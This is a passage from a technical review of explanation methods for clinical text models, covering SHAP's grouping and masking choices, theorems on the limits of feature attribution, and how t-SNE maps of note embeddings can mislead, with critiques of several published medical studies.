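For text classifiers, the SHAP library defaults to a different approximation, called PartitionExplainer, as shown in *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a worked example from its documentation. PartitionExplainer builds a tree by grouping neighbouring tokens into phrases and phrases into longer passages. It divides the prediction between the two halves of the text, then divides each half's credit between its own halves, and so on down to single tokens. At each split it tests the pieces with and without the rest of the text. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players who belong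 to groups.

The choice of groups affects the scores:

| Grouping | no | chest | pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | −0.267 | +0.133 | +0.133 |
| "no" / "chest pain" | −0.350 | +0.175 | +0.175 |
| "no chest" / "pain" | −0.225 | +0.175 | +0.050 |

Every row sums to zero, and "chest" and "pain" are positive in all of them. Scoring the whole phrase as one unit would give 0, which is correct and much harder to misread.

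Grouping makes the calculation feasible, but it still takes many model runs. With a balanced tree, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of tokens, and a 512-token text needs about 175,000. Users can limit the number of runs. When the software reaches the limit, it divides the credit for each passage it has not yet split evenly among that passage's tokens, including tokens the model ignored. With a low limit, the explanation of a long discharge summary can therefore show whole passages in one colour even when some words in them matter more than others.

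### What stands in for a missing word

When SHAP explains a prediction from tabular data, it can replace a patient's cholesterol with values from other patients, so the baseline is the average prediction. A clinical note has no columns, so the software must either delete a word or put something in its place, and the scores SHAP assigns to the words depend on that choice.

*More Than Words* (2021) replaces missing tokens with the "unknown" token from the model's vocabulary. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example from the Python package shapiq, uses a mask token instead. SHAP's text tool lets the user choose the mask token and whether to collapse a run of masks into one, so two hospitals could run the same package on the same note and model and get different scores because they chose different settings.

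The three-word note shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the classifier gives 0.25 for three mask tokens, because they contain little information about the patient, and 0.50 for "chest pain" after a mask, because the masked word might be a denial. Suppose the other predictions stay the same. A third option is to take missing words from a reference text, "new chest pain", for which the classifier gives 0.80.

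| Stand-in for a missing word | no | chest | pain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the word is deleted) | −0.267 | +0.133 | +0.133 | 0 |
| Mask token | −0.217 | +0.033 | +0.033 | −0.15 |
| Matching word from "new chest pain" | −0.700 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but each row answers a different question. The last row explains why this note gets a lower estimate than "new chest pain", and it attributes the whole difference to "no", as a doctor would. But someone has to choose a sensible reference for every note, and the two texts have to line up word for word, which is rarely possible outside short, formulaic sentences.

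Work on images shows that a poor replacement for missing input can make an explanation uninformative. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out parts of a picture skewed the model's output towards unrelated classes and made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones. Dropping those parts from the input of a transformer, the type of network BERT is, reduced the problem substantially. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), which studies models that read both text and images, also argues that replacements introduce their own signals. Its method instead blocks the model's attention to the missing token.

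The evidence from text is milder. *SyntaxShap* (2024) measured how faithful explanations of text-generating models were, either blocking attention to words or replacing them with random ones. The choice made little difference for Mistral 7B and slightly more for the older GPT-2, and the relative performance of the explanation methods stayed the same. This offers some reassurance to researchers comparing methods but is less help to a clinician reading one note, because individual word scores can change a lot even when the averages barely change.

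Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* that researchers could not check whether the stand-in for a word removes that word's information. They propose learning the best stand-in for each model, which adds another procedure that users have to trust.

Masking part of a number can change its value instead of removing it. In *TabSHAP*'s example, masking the "5" in "Age: 50" can leave the model with an age of 0. The same could happen to a dose or a potassium level in a note. *TabSHAP* avoids this by removing the label and value together. This works for table rows, but in free text someone has to identify each label and its value first.

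The scale of the output can also change how SHAP ranks two words, and it is set in a line of code that the reader of the explanation never sees. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* explains log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, instead of the probability $p$. For "no chest pain", "chest" and "pain" tie on the probability scale, but on the log-odds scale "chest" gets +0.78 and "pain" +0.64.

### What complete and linear scores cannot tell a user

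*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies scores that are complete and linear, as SHAP's are. Completeness is the sum rule. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

Their user wants to know how the model behaves near one case, for instance whether its output rises or falls as cholesterol increases slightly. The theorem has three conditions:

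1. The input can vary over an interval around its present value.
2. The baseline data include values outside the immediate neighbourhood.
3. The possible models include ones that behave one way near the case and another way further off.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. If a rule's worst-case chance of correctly identifying one behaviour is 80%, its worst-case chance of correctly identifying the alternative is at most 20%.

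The proof uses a model that adds together a separate function of each input. In such a model, the score for cholesterol is its contribution at this patient's level minus its average contribution over the baseline patients. Changing how the model responds to cholesterol levels far from this patient's changes that average, so the score can take any value while the model's behaviour around this patient stays the same. A model whose output rises with cholesterol near this patient's level can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls. So a positive score does not show that increasing an input would raise the output, and a zero score does not show that the model is insensitive to the input.

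The theorem covers the worst case, so SHAP might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to guessing.

None of the data was text, and the theorem as stated does not cover words that are either present or absent, because such an input has only two values and no interval around either. The paper extends its argument only to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

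A similar problem still arises in text as soon as two words interact. Consider two invented models reading "old infarct", meaning a past heart attack:

| Words kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| old | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| infarct | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| old, infarct | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SHAP gives "old" a score of 0 and "infarct" a score of +0.40 in both models, so the scores can't be used to tell the models apart. In model B, "old" has no effect on the estimate. In model A, it raises the estimate when it stands alone, as a sign of an elderly patient, and lowers it next to "infarct", as a reassuring detail, and the two effects cancel in the average. Deleting "old" from the note raises A's estimate from 0.50 to 0.60 and leaves B's unchanged.

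Running the model again on an edited note shows how the edit changes the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing models directly in this way, and they prove that enough runs will give a reliable answer if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. In their example, testing whether a model responds to a watermark covering ten pixels takes roughly 20,000 runs for over 90% sensitivity. Words take far fewer runs to test. Deleting each word of a 500-word note in turn takes 500, although testing every pair takes another 124,750. A realistic rewrite, such as changing "no chest pain" to "chest pain", is usually a better test than a deletion because it leaves a sentence that a doctor might write. However, direct testing covers only the changes that somebody thinks to try.

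### "HTN" and "hypertension" in one note

Suppose a note contains both "HTN" and "hypertension", and a classifier puts the patient's risk of kidney disease at 0.10 with neither word and at 0.30 with either or both. Deleting just one of the words leaves the risk at 0.30, which shows only that the word is not necessary when the rest of the note is present. SHAP divides the whole 0.20 difference from the baseline between the two words, giving each +0.10. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) works through the same pattern with an invented pair of redundant words.

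SHAP does better here, since it at least shows that blood pressure matters. But if a diagnosis appears under three names, each name gets a third of the credit and could rank below a less important finding that appears once. Copied text has the same effect, because SHAP's text software scores each occurrence of a word separately.

The division also depends on the model having treated the two words alike. If they usually appear together in the training notes, a model can predict equally well by relying on either. Suppose a developer trains the classifier twice, changing only the random seed:

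| Model | HTN | hypertension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | +0.18 | +0.02 | +0.20 |
| Second training run | +0.02 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Average | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking in this situation can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking orders the words as each model's own scores do. A stable ranking stays the same whichever of the equally good models the developer happened to train. A complete ranking orders every pair of words without ties, a meaning unrelated to SHAP's sum rule. Such a ranking must put one word of a pair first, say "HTN". If it is also stable, it must put "HTN" first for the second model too, which is unfaithful because that model's scores put the other word first.

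The theorem is close to common sense once two such models exist, so the important question is when they do. Caraker and colleagues argue that they are inevitable if two inputs are correlated and training involves chance but treats both inputs symmetrically. Each input should then rank higher half the time. In a table of breast-cancer measurements, two measures of cell-nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places at a rate of 48% across 50 retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped at a rate of only 2%. Correlated inputs must therefore also matter about equally for their order to be this unstable.

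This instability is different from the sampling noise in SHAP itself. Caraker and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one small neural network, changing only the patients used as the baseline, and 11% of the pairs of measurements had unstable rankings. When they retrained the network 20 times instead, 87% did, so running SHAP again on the same model would not reveal most of the instability.

The proposed remedy is to average the scores over many retrained models. Averaging ranks inputs correctly when they differ clearly in importance and gives interchangeable ones nearly equal scores, such as +0.10 each for "HTN" and "hypertension". On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the swap rate from 19% to 4%. For the two measures of nucleus size, the rate was still 30% with 25 models. The study reports a rate of zero with 50 models, but it trained only 50, so there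 was probably no second set to compare with the first.

Averaging across models cannot show which words the deployed model relied on. If the hospital uses the first model, its estimate for this patient relied on "HTN", and the tie describes only the whole set of possible models. The average is useful to a researcher asking which findings predict kidney disease, but less useful to a clinician who wants to know why this system produced this number.

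The four-line proof also applies to text classifiers if two equally good models disagree. The argument that they must disagree is harder to apply, because BERT-type classifiers usually start from the same pretrained network, which already represents "HTN" and "hypertension" differently. The tokenizer may also split one word and not the other. Fine-tuning therefore does not treat the two words symmetrically, and every retrained copy might rely more on the same one.

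The available tests suggest that disagreement is common in text but not universal. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film-review sentences with five random seeds. About 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had unstable rankings, including the pair "not" and "bad". They measured attention weights, not SHAP scores, and call the result preliminary. They also trained 50 tree-based models on word frequencies from newsgroup posts. The top-scoring word was unstable in 60% of the posts, even though the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.905. Neither test used clinical notes, but the second suggests that the top word alone may be an unreliable explanation.

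Retraining a clinical model 25 times is expensive, and a hospital that bought its model usually cannot do it. Adding up the scores of words that mean the same thing is a partial fix that avoids retraining. In the example, both models then give blood pressure a total of +0.20, so they no longer disagree. Someone has to decide which words belong together, or use a medical dictionary to group them. Adding up scores also doesn't help with findings that have different meanings but tend to occur together, such as hypertension and diabetes.

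## t-SNE: how it maps clinical text and what the maps can show

t-SNE maps a model's embeddings of text, whereas LIME and SHAP score the words behind a prediction. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008 as a way to plot data with many dimensions. A standard BERT embedding represents a note as 768 numbers, so each note is a point in a 768-dimensional space. t-SNE places these points on a two-dimensional map and is designed to keep neighbours together.

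Every flat map of 768-dimensional data distorts something. In 768 dimensions, 769 notes can all be equally far from one another, but on a page at most three can. The t-SNE formulas determine which distortions the method allows.

### From embeddings to a map

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of note $i$. t-SNE first converts distances into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

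This is a bell curve centred on note $i$, rescaled so that the shares of all the other notes sum to 1. The width $\sigma_i$ sets how quickly the share falls with distance, and each note has its own. The user chooses a single number, the perplexity, and the software adjusts every $\sigma_i$ until

$$2^{H_i}=\text{perplexity},\qquad H_i=-\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}.$$

Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours a note has. A note with 30 equally close neighbours and no others nearby has a perplexity of 30. t-SNE then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of notes, $n$, giving $p_{ij}=(p_{j|i}+p_{i|j})/2n$, so that the probabilities of all pairs sum to 1.

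On the page, note $i$ sits at $y_i$, and a different curve gives the probabilities:

$$q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve comes from Student's t-distribution, the "t" in the name, and has a much heavier tail than a bell curve. A bell curve with $\sigma=1$ falls to 0.61 at a distance of 1 and to 0.011 at a distance of 3. The map's curve reaches those values at distances of 0.8 and 9.4. If we ignore the two denominators, a note at distance 3 in the original space would therefore land almost twelve times as far away on the map as a note at distance 1. This stretching gives crowded points some room but also widens the gaps between groups.

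t-SNE then looks for positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the $q$ values match the $p$ values:

$$C=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE penalises separating true neighbours more heavily than placing false neighbours together. A pair with similarity $p=0.01$ in the original data and $q=0.001$ on the map adds 0.023 to the total that t-SNE minimises, while a pair with the values swapped subtracts 0.002. t-SNE penalises false neighbours only indirectly, because the $q$ values must sum to 1 and a higher $q$ for one pair leaves less for the others.

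The search begins with all the points scattered at random near the centre of the page. At each step, a point moves towards the points whose $p$ exceeds their $q$ and away from the rest. For the first few hundred steps, the software multiplies every $p$ by a constant, often 4 or 12, which pulls the points into tight clumps. This is called early exaggeration. The search usually ends in a local minimum, so a different random start can give a different map.

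### Which features of a map carry meaning

Closeness is the most informative feature, since the cost function mainly protects near neighbours. Even so, some points that look like neighbours are not.

Distances between clusters mean much less. With $\sigma=1$, the bell curve is about $10^{-22}$ at a distance of 10 and $10^{-87}$ at a distance of 20. Both are effectively zero, so the loss that t-SNE minimizes barely changes if the map puts the farther cluster closer than the nearer one.

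Cluster size is also an unreliable guide to how varied the notes are. If two groups of notes are far apart and differ only in that every distance within the second group is ten times as large, each $\sigma_i$ in the second group is also ten times as large. The probabilities are then the same for both groups and give t-SNE no basis for drawing them differently. A map can therefore make a set of near-identical template notes look as varied as a set of free-form ones.

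The axes of a t-SNE map have no meaning, because rotating or flipping the map leaves every distance on it unchanged. *Information Extraction from Clinical Texts with Generative Pre-trained Transformer Models* nevertheless treats them as meaningful. It maps the texts on which GPT models had done poorly, then tests whether right and wrong answers differ in their mean position on each of the two coordinates, even though rotating the map by 90 degrees would swap the two results.

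### When clusters in the data show up on the map

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) gave the first proof that t-SNE can display clusters correctly. Earlier work by Linderman and Steinerberger had shown that points from one cluster move together, but it did not rule out several clusters merging. Arora and colleagues also tracked the clusters' centres and proved that they stay apart. On the finished map, two points from one cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside that cluster.

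The theorem needs early exaggeration and data that meet three conditions. Here $b$ is a cluster's typical squared distance, and $\gamma$ is a number that sets how strict the conditions are:

1. No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.
2. Within a cluster, every squared distance is at least $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within $b$.
3. Between two clusters, every squared distance is at least $(1+\gamma\ln n)$ times the larger of their two $b$ values.

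For 10,000 notes, $\gamma=0.1$ and a typical distance of 1, notes in the same cluster must be at least 0.95 apart and notes in different clusters at least 1.39 apart. For round, bell-shaped clusters in $d$ dimensions, the centres need to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the clusters have a radius of about $d^{1/2}$. With 768 dimensions, that means a separation of about 5 and a radius of about 28, so t-SNE can separate groups that overlap heavily. A projection onto a random plane would need a separation comparable to the radius.

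The second condition rules out duplicates. Real collections of clinical notes will often break it, because hospital staff copy so much text. Two identical notes are at distance zero, which no value of $\gamma$ allows. A BERT model that reads only the first 512 tokens also gives identical embeddings to two notes that differ only after that point.

A map can still succeed when the data break the condition, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the conditions on seven datasets with known clusters, none of them text. The third condition failed on all seven, for every $\gamma$ they tried. They also found five real datasets whose clusters did not show up in t-SNE maps, which looked like a ball, a tangle or a diamond full of small fragments. Changing the perplexity from 10 to 150 did not help on the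 three they retested. Better optimisation did not help either, and a rival method that showed the clusters clearly scored worse on t-SNE's cost function. The fault therefore lay in the cost function itself, so a featureless map is weak evidence that the data have no groups.

*Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) adds a guarantee for a modified t-SNE when the number of clusters stays fixed as the data grow, whereas Arora and colleagues let that number grow too. A fixed number suits medicine better because doctors can act on only a few patient groups, but the guarantee still assumes that the data have clusters.

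### Adding 1,000 to every squared distance

According to these theorems, if the data contains clusters, t-SNE will show them. Someone reading a map needs the converse, that clusters in the map imply clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that this does not hold. The key fact is that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged.

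Take a note with one neighbour at a distance of 1 and another at a distance of 3, let $\sigma=2$, and add 1,000 to the squared distances:

| | Near note | Far note |
|---|---|---|
| Original distance | 1 | 3 |
| Original squared distance | 1 | 9 |
| New squared distance | 1,001 | 1,009 |
| New distance | 31.64 | 31.76 |
| Neighbour probability, before and after | 73% | 27% |

The far note is at first three times as far away as the near one, and afterwards only 0.4% farther away. The probabilities stay the same because the constant multiplies every term in the formula's numerator and denominator by $e^{-1000/8}=e^{-125}$, which cancels. The perplexity depends only on these probabilities, so the software picks the same $\sigma$, and every later step uses only the probabilities.

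The silhouette score, the usual measure of clustering, does reflect the change. It compares a point's average distance to its own cluster, $a$, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, $b$. When $b$ is larger, the score is $(b-a)/b$. The score falls from 0.67 when $a=1$ and $b=3$, which indicates strong clustering, to 0.004 when $a=31.64$ and $b=31.76$, which indicates almost none.

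Bergam and colleagues proved more generally that for any clustered dataset, there is another with arbitrarily weak clusters and exactly the same set of possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A map with perfectly separated clusters (a silhouette score of 1) can come from data with any score between 0 and 1. Many analysts first reduce the dimensions of their embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), a linear method that keeps the directions of greatest variation. The match between maps is then no longer exact, but in simulations the maps still looked alike while the strength of the clusters in the data varied widely.

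The distances keep their order, so the nearest note is still the nearest. But a note that is 0.4% closer than the others is a poor basis for calling two patients similar.

Ignoring a constant added to every squared distance can also help. Random noise spread over many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to each squared distance, so t-SNE may show real groups despite the noise. But the user cannot tell from the map whether it has revealed a pattern hidden by noise or exaggerated a trivial one.

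t-SNE maps also become unstable when all the distances between points are nearly equal. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1%, and got strikingly different maps depending on how they changed them. Many high-dimensional datasets have nearly equal distances. Computing the distances is an easy way to check whether this is true of a particular hospital's embeddings.

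### Outliers and central points

t-SNE is a bad tool for spotting unusual patients, because they may not appear as lone dots far from the rest. In a map of $n$ notes, every note's neighbour probabilities sum to 1 however remote the note is, so its pairs hold at least $1/(2n)$ of the total probability. To match that, t-SNE has to put the note near others. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large dataset the gap between one point and all the others can never exceed about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the map, however large the gap is in the original data. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 financial transactions that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. A t-SNE map could hide a patient with a rare disease, or a note filed under the wrong person, in the same way.

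A point in the middle of the data can distort a t-SNE map more than one far away. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. When they added one point at the overall average, the map no longer showed two clusters. In 2,000 dimensions, two points from a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension are about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of almost every other point.

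They saw a milder version of this effect in text embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 deliberately placed points halved the map's silhouette score, while adding 1,100 outliers did no harm. In hospital records, a blank template or a very generic note might naturally sit near the centre of the embeddings and have a similar effect.

### The four studies that a review counted as explanations

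In their 2024 review, Huang and colleagues listed four studies as using t-SNE to explain medical text models. The studies used their maps for different purposes, and the evidence behind the maps varies a lot.

*Interpretable Segmentation of Medical Free-Text Records Based on Word Embeddings* (Dobrakowski, Mykowiecka and colleagues, 2019) analyses about 100,000 visits to Polish clinics. It averages the embeddings of the medical terms extracted from each visit, then groups the visits within each specialty using a standard clustering algorithm. The paper rightly clusters the embeddings themselves and uses t-SNE only to draw the result, so the map's distortions cannot affect the groups.

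They concluded that the groups reflected medical conditions and had outside evidence for this. Two clustering algorithms largely agreed on the groups, with scores from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In family medicine, one cluster matched diagnosis codes for respiratory disease and another matched codes for metabolic and circulatory disease, although the algorithm's input did not include any codes.

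Dobrakowski and colleagues also checked who had written the notes. In psychiatry, two of the five clusters, with 184 and 179 visits, each matched a single doctor. The same happened in other specialties with widely separated clusters, such as paediatrics and cardiology. The doctors' writing habits are a more likely explanation than unusual patients. The psychiatry clusters were also among the more stable ones, with an agreement score of 0.81, so a stable, well-separated cluster may still be medically uninteresting.

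In *Patient representation learning and interpretable evaluation using clinical notes*, Sushil, Šuster and colleagues (2018) used t-SNE to map patients from MIMIC. They built two kinds of embedding from each patient's notes, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and coloured the map by main diagnosis. Patients with the same type of diagnosis often lay close together, and they concluded that similar patients had similar embeddings. The maps looked much alike at most perplexities, apart from rotation.

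The map showed only the five most common of 20 diagnostic categories, so it looks tidier than a map of all 20 would. Classifiers trained on the embeddings are a better test. Across all 20 categories, they scored 0.65 and 0.68 on a weighted F-score, where 1 is perfect. This supports the claim that the embeddings contain diagnostic information, although plain word counts scored 0.70. The embeddings clearly beat word counts at predicting death within 30 days of discharge, scoring 0.80 and 0.77 against 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. A map coloured by diagnosis could not have shown this. The same embeddings also predicted the patient's sex well, so colouring the map by something other than diagnosis might have suggested a different conclusion.

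The best-supported map of the four comes from Minot, Cheney and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*. They embedded about 1,300 clinical documents with an off-the-shelf BERT model, and documents about male and female patients formed separate clusters although the model hadn't been trained to tell them apart. They then classified each document by its nearest neighbours among the embeddings, without using the map. BERT scored 0.69 and Clinical BERT 0.44 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the separation was present in the embeddings themselves but weaker in the medical model.

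Minot and colleagues also tested where the signal came from by deleting 20 hand-picked words, such as "she" and "gentleman", from the notes. The deletion cut a BERT classifier's score for predicting sex from 0.94 to −0.06 after one pass through the training data, but the score recovered to 0.88 after ten passes. The rest of a note therefore also contains information about the patient's sex, and a map that lost its two clusters after the deletion would have misled readers into thinking that information was gone.

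In their comparison of single words, Flomax, a drug for prostate problems, ranked 11th among the words that most distinguished men's from women's notes in MIMIC, but 10,891st when ranked by its BERT embedding. Maps of general-purpose word embeddings can mislead because they mainly show how people use words outside hospitals.

In *DICE*, Bhatt, Roberts and colleagues (2021) studied drug labels rather than patient notes, using models to pick out the sentences that state what a drug is for. For one set of maps, they took four words ("aspirin", "heart", "azithromycin" and "cancer") and plotted the ten most similar words according to each of four embedding models. The medical models gave tighter clusters than one trained on Twitter, and they concluded that the medical models had superior "explainability". This does not follow, because t-SNE rescales distances separately for each dataset, so tighter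 clusters on one map are not evidence of tighter embeddings. Four words are also a very small sample. The medical embeddings did lead to slightly more accurate classifiers, with Matthews coefficients of 0.857 to 0.878 against 0.849 for the Twitter embeddings, but this does not show that they are easier to explain.

The second set of maps showed how five BERT-type models separated the two kinds of sentence. The classes lay closer together for BioBERT, a biomedical model, and Bhatt and colleagues suggested that this might explain why medical training had helped so little. But the gap on the map was a poor guide to how well BioBERT separated the classes, since it scored 0.917, second of the nine models tested and just behind the leader's 0.921.

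None of the four studies tested whether a map helped a clinician make a decision.

### Is t-SNE a "local" explanation?

Huang and colleagues call t-SNE "local", probably because they confuse preserving small neighbourhoods with explaining one prediction. They are also inconsistent, since later in the same review they write that LIME, SHAP and t-SNE offer both global and local views.

None of the four studies used t-SNE to explain a single prediction, so "local" does not fit, and Dobrakowski and colleagues had no predictive model to explain. "Global" fits only a little better. A map covers many notes at once, but it shows how a model arranges them, not how the model turns an embedding into a prediction. A classifier's final layer may ignore the direction that separates two clusters. A t-SNE map is more accurately described as a picture of a model's embeddings, with "local" and "global" kept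 for methods that explain predictions.

### Maps from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use t-SNE widely, often with less checking than Minot and colleagues did. *Empowering PET imaging reporting with retrieval-augmented large language models* maps 211,813 PET scan reports and finds what it calls clinically meaningful groups for lung cancer, breast cancer, lymphoma and particular types of scan. But its labels come from searching the reports for those terms. Reports that contain "lung cancer" have similar wording almost by definition, so the map shows little more than that the embeddings respond to vocabulary.

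*Multimodal BEHRT*, a study of breast cancer prognosis, maps French medical reports and finds that they cluster by the department that wrote them, with radiology reports in one group and cytology reports in another. This result is plausible, and the map is harmless as a first look at the data, but it shows little about prognosis.

*Unsupervised Deep Learning of Electronic Health Records to Characterize Heterogeneity* showed the single-doctor problem again. It used UMAP, a related mapping method, on the latest notes of 3,454 patients with dementia, and the notes grouped by provider. The researchers then aligned the providers' embeddings with one another and found three patient groups. This correction was sensible, but if one clinic sees sicker patients, aligning its notes with everyone else's may remove a real difference.

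*Multi-task Cross-modal Learning for Chest X-ray Image Retrieval* compares three models by how cleanly their maps separate normal from abnormal X-ray studies. The fine-tuned model's map shows two distinct groups, which the paper interprets as a sign of clinically meaningful representations. Task-specific training should produce some separation, but the width of the gap between the groups cannot measure how much, given the work of Bergam and colleagues.

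*Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes*, by contrast, infers that its four classes of note will probably be hard to classify, because they are thoroughly mixed on every map. That may be true, but the maps are weak evidence for it. If two classes of note differ by three standard deviations in one of 768 independent dimensions and not at all in the others, a classifier that uses that dimension gets 93% of the notes right. However, the average squared distance between two notes is 1,536 if they belong to the same class and 1,545 if they don't, and individual squared distances vary by about 78 by chance. A note's near neighbours therefore come from both classes, and a map based on neighbours will look mixed.

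### Checks that would support a claim made from a map

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business often use such maps both to explore data and to confirm conclusions, in ways that can mislead. t-SNE is good for exploring data, but a claim that two groups of patients differ needs evidence from outside the map.

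The easiest check is to rerun t-SNE with several random seeds and perplexities. A cluster that appears only once is not worth pursuing. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, 2020) offers an interactive tool that shows how the settings affect a map and how well each part of the map preserves its neighbourhoods. But reruns test only stability. The dataset with 1,000 added to every squared distance gives the same misleading picture at every perplexity, so reruns would not expose it.

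Measuring the clusters in the original embedding space does expose it, since the silhouette score there falls from 0.67 to 0.004. Another good measure, close to the one Minot and colleagues used, is the share of each note's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the note. If a clustering algorithm defines the groups, it should run on the embeddings, not the map's coordinates.

A simple classifier trained on the embeddings can find differences that comparing neighbours does not reveal, as in the example with 768 dimensions. It needs to be tested on patients who were not in the training data, because notes are copied from one admission to the next and the same text could otherwise appear in both the training and test sets. It also needs to be compared with plain word counts, which did better than the embeddings on diagnosis in the MIMIC study. A good score shows that the embeddings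 contain the information, but not that a deployed model uses it to make predictions. Testing that requires changing the input or the embedding and checking whether the output changes.

Colouring the same map by author, department, template and note length takes a few minutes and would catch many of the false discoveries described above. If the clusters match the authors, analysts can then test whether the supposed medical pattern also appears among notes by a single author.

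Clinicians can check claims about similar patients by judging the pairs directly. Zelina (2026), in *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes*, calculated similarity scores from the full embeddings and had three clinical experts help validate them. A doctor looking for past patients who resemble a current one needs a list based on such scores, with the patients' notes attached.

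## Clinical uses in studies and hospitals, and what regulators ask for

Researchers have used LIME, SHAP and t-SNE on texts ranging from MRI orders to social media posts, but few have tested the resulting explanations. The fullest count is a 2024 review by Huang and colleagues, which covers papers published from 2018 to 2022. They searched four databases for work on natural language processing in healthcare and found 4,147 papers. They removed irrelevant papers, leaving 234, and then duplicates, leaving 146. After screening titles and abstracts, they read 110 papers in full and kept 42. The 68 they rejected included 25 that didn't use deep learning and 21 that were reviews.

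t-SNE appears in four of the 42 papers, LIME in three and SHAP in three. These are ten different papers. The true number of LIME and SHAP studies from those years is probably higher. The review excluded simpler models, such as the decision-tree ensembles for which SHAP is quick to compute. It also ends in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT.

Only three of the 42 papers included a dedicated evaluation of their explanations. One had developers inspect them, another had clinicians do so, and the third introduced a numerical index. None of the three used LIME, SHAP or t-SNE. Of the 42 papers, five shared their code and 32 used private data. All six LIME and SHAP papers used data that Huang and colleagues class as private, and none shared code, so outsiders can't rerun the explanations to check whether they are stable or faithful.

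One of the six uses SHAP on a model that scores requests for proposals, which organisations use to invite suppliers to bid, so it isn't about patients. Another uses LIME on a model that detects depression in text. The other four involve decisions closer to everyday care, although clinicians didn't write all of the text.

### Four early cases

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI*, trained a recurrent neural network, which reads a text word by word, on doctors' orders for brain MRI scans and the radiology reports that followed. The model predicted whether an order followed the American College of Radiology's guidelines and whether the scan was likely to find an abnormality. LIME picked out the words in the order that seemed to drive the prediction.

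Such keywords can suggest why the model expects a normal scan, but a patient may still need one to rule out a tumour. Huang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the keywords make it possible to justify whether a patient should have the scan. LIME does suit this task in one respect, because orders are usually short. Mardaoui and Garreau found steady scores on short reviews, so LIME's explanations of an order may well be stable. Stability would not show that they are faithful to a recurrent network, and the review records no evaluation of them.

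Ozyegen, Kabe and Cevik (2022), in *Word-level text highlighting of medical texts for telehealth services*, compared three ways of highlighting important words to help doctors answer online patients faster. The first used TF-IDF values alone, the second combined TF-IDF and word embeddings with LIME explanations of a classifier, and the third used a neural network trained directly to predict which words to highlight. They judged the network successful at finding medically relevant terms.

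This study did score its highlights, so the review's count of three evaluations looks slightly low. But the scores measure plausibility and don't show whether doctors reply sooner or miss less. The study also gives reason to question using LIME for this job. A doctor reading a patient's message wants to see the important symptoms, whether or not a classifier relied on them, and a model trained on examples of good highlighting is designed to mark those symptoms directly.

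*Discrete-time survival analysis in the critically ill* (Thorsen-Meyer et al., 2022) used the records of 37,355 admissions to ten Danish intensive care units. Free text was only one input, alongside medical history and frequent measurements. A recurrent network estimated each patient's chance of surviving to several later dates, and SHAP showed which parts of the record raised or lowered the estimate. The concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs that the model ranks in the right order, was between 0.69 and 0.73, depending on how long after admission the model ran. That was better than a standard survival model, but the model still ranked more than a quarter of the pairs wrongly, so even a faithful explanation would often explain a poor estimate.

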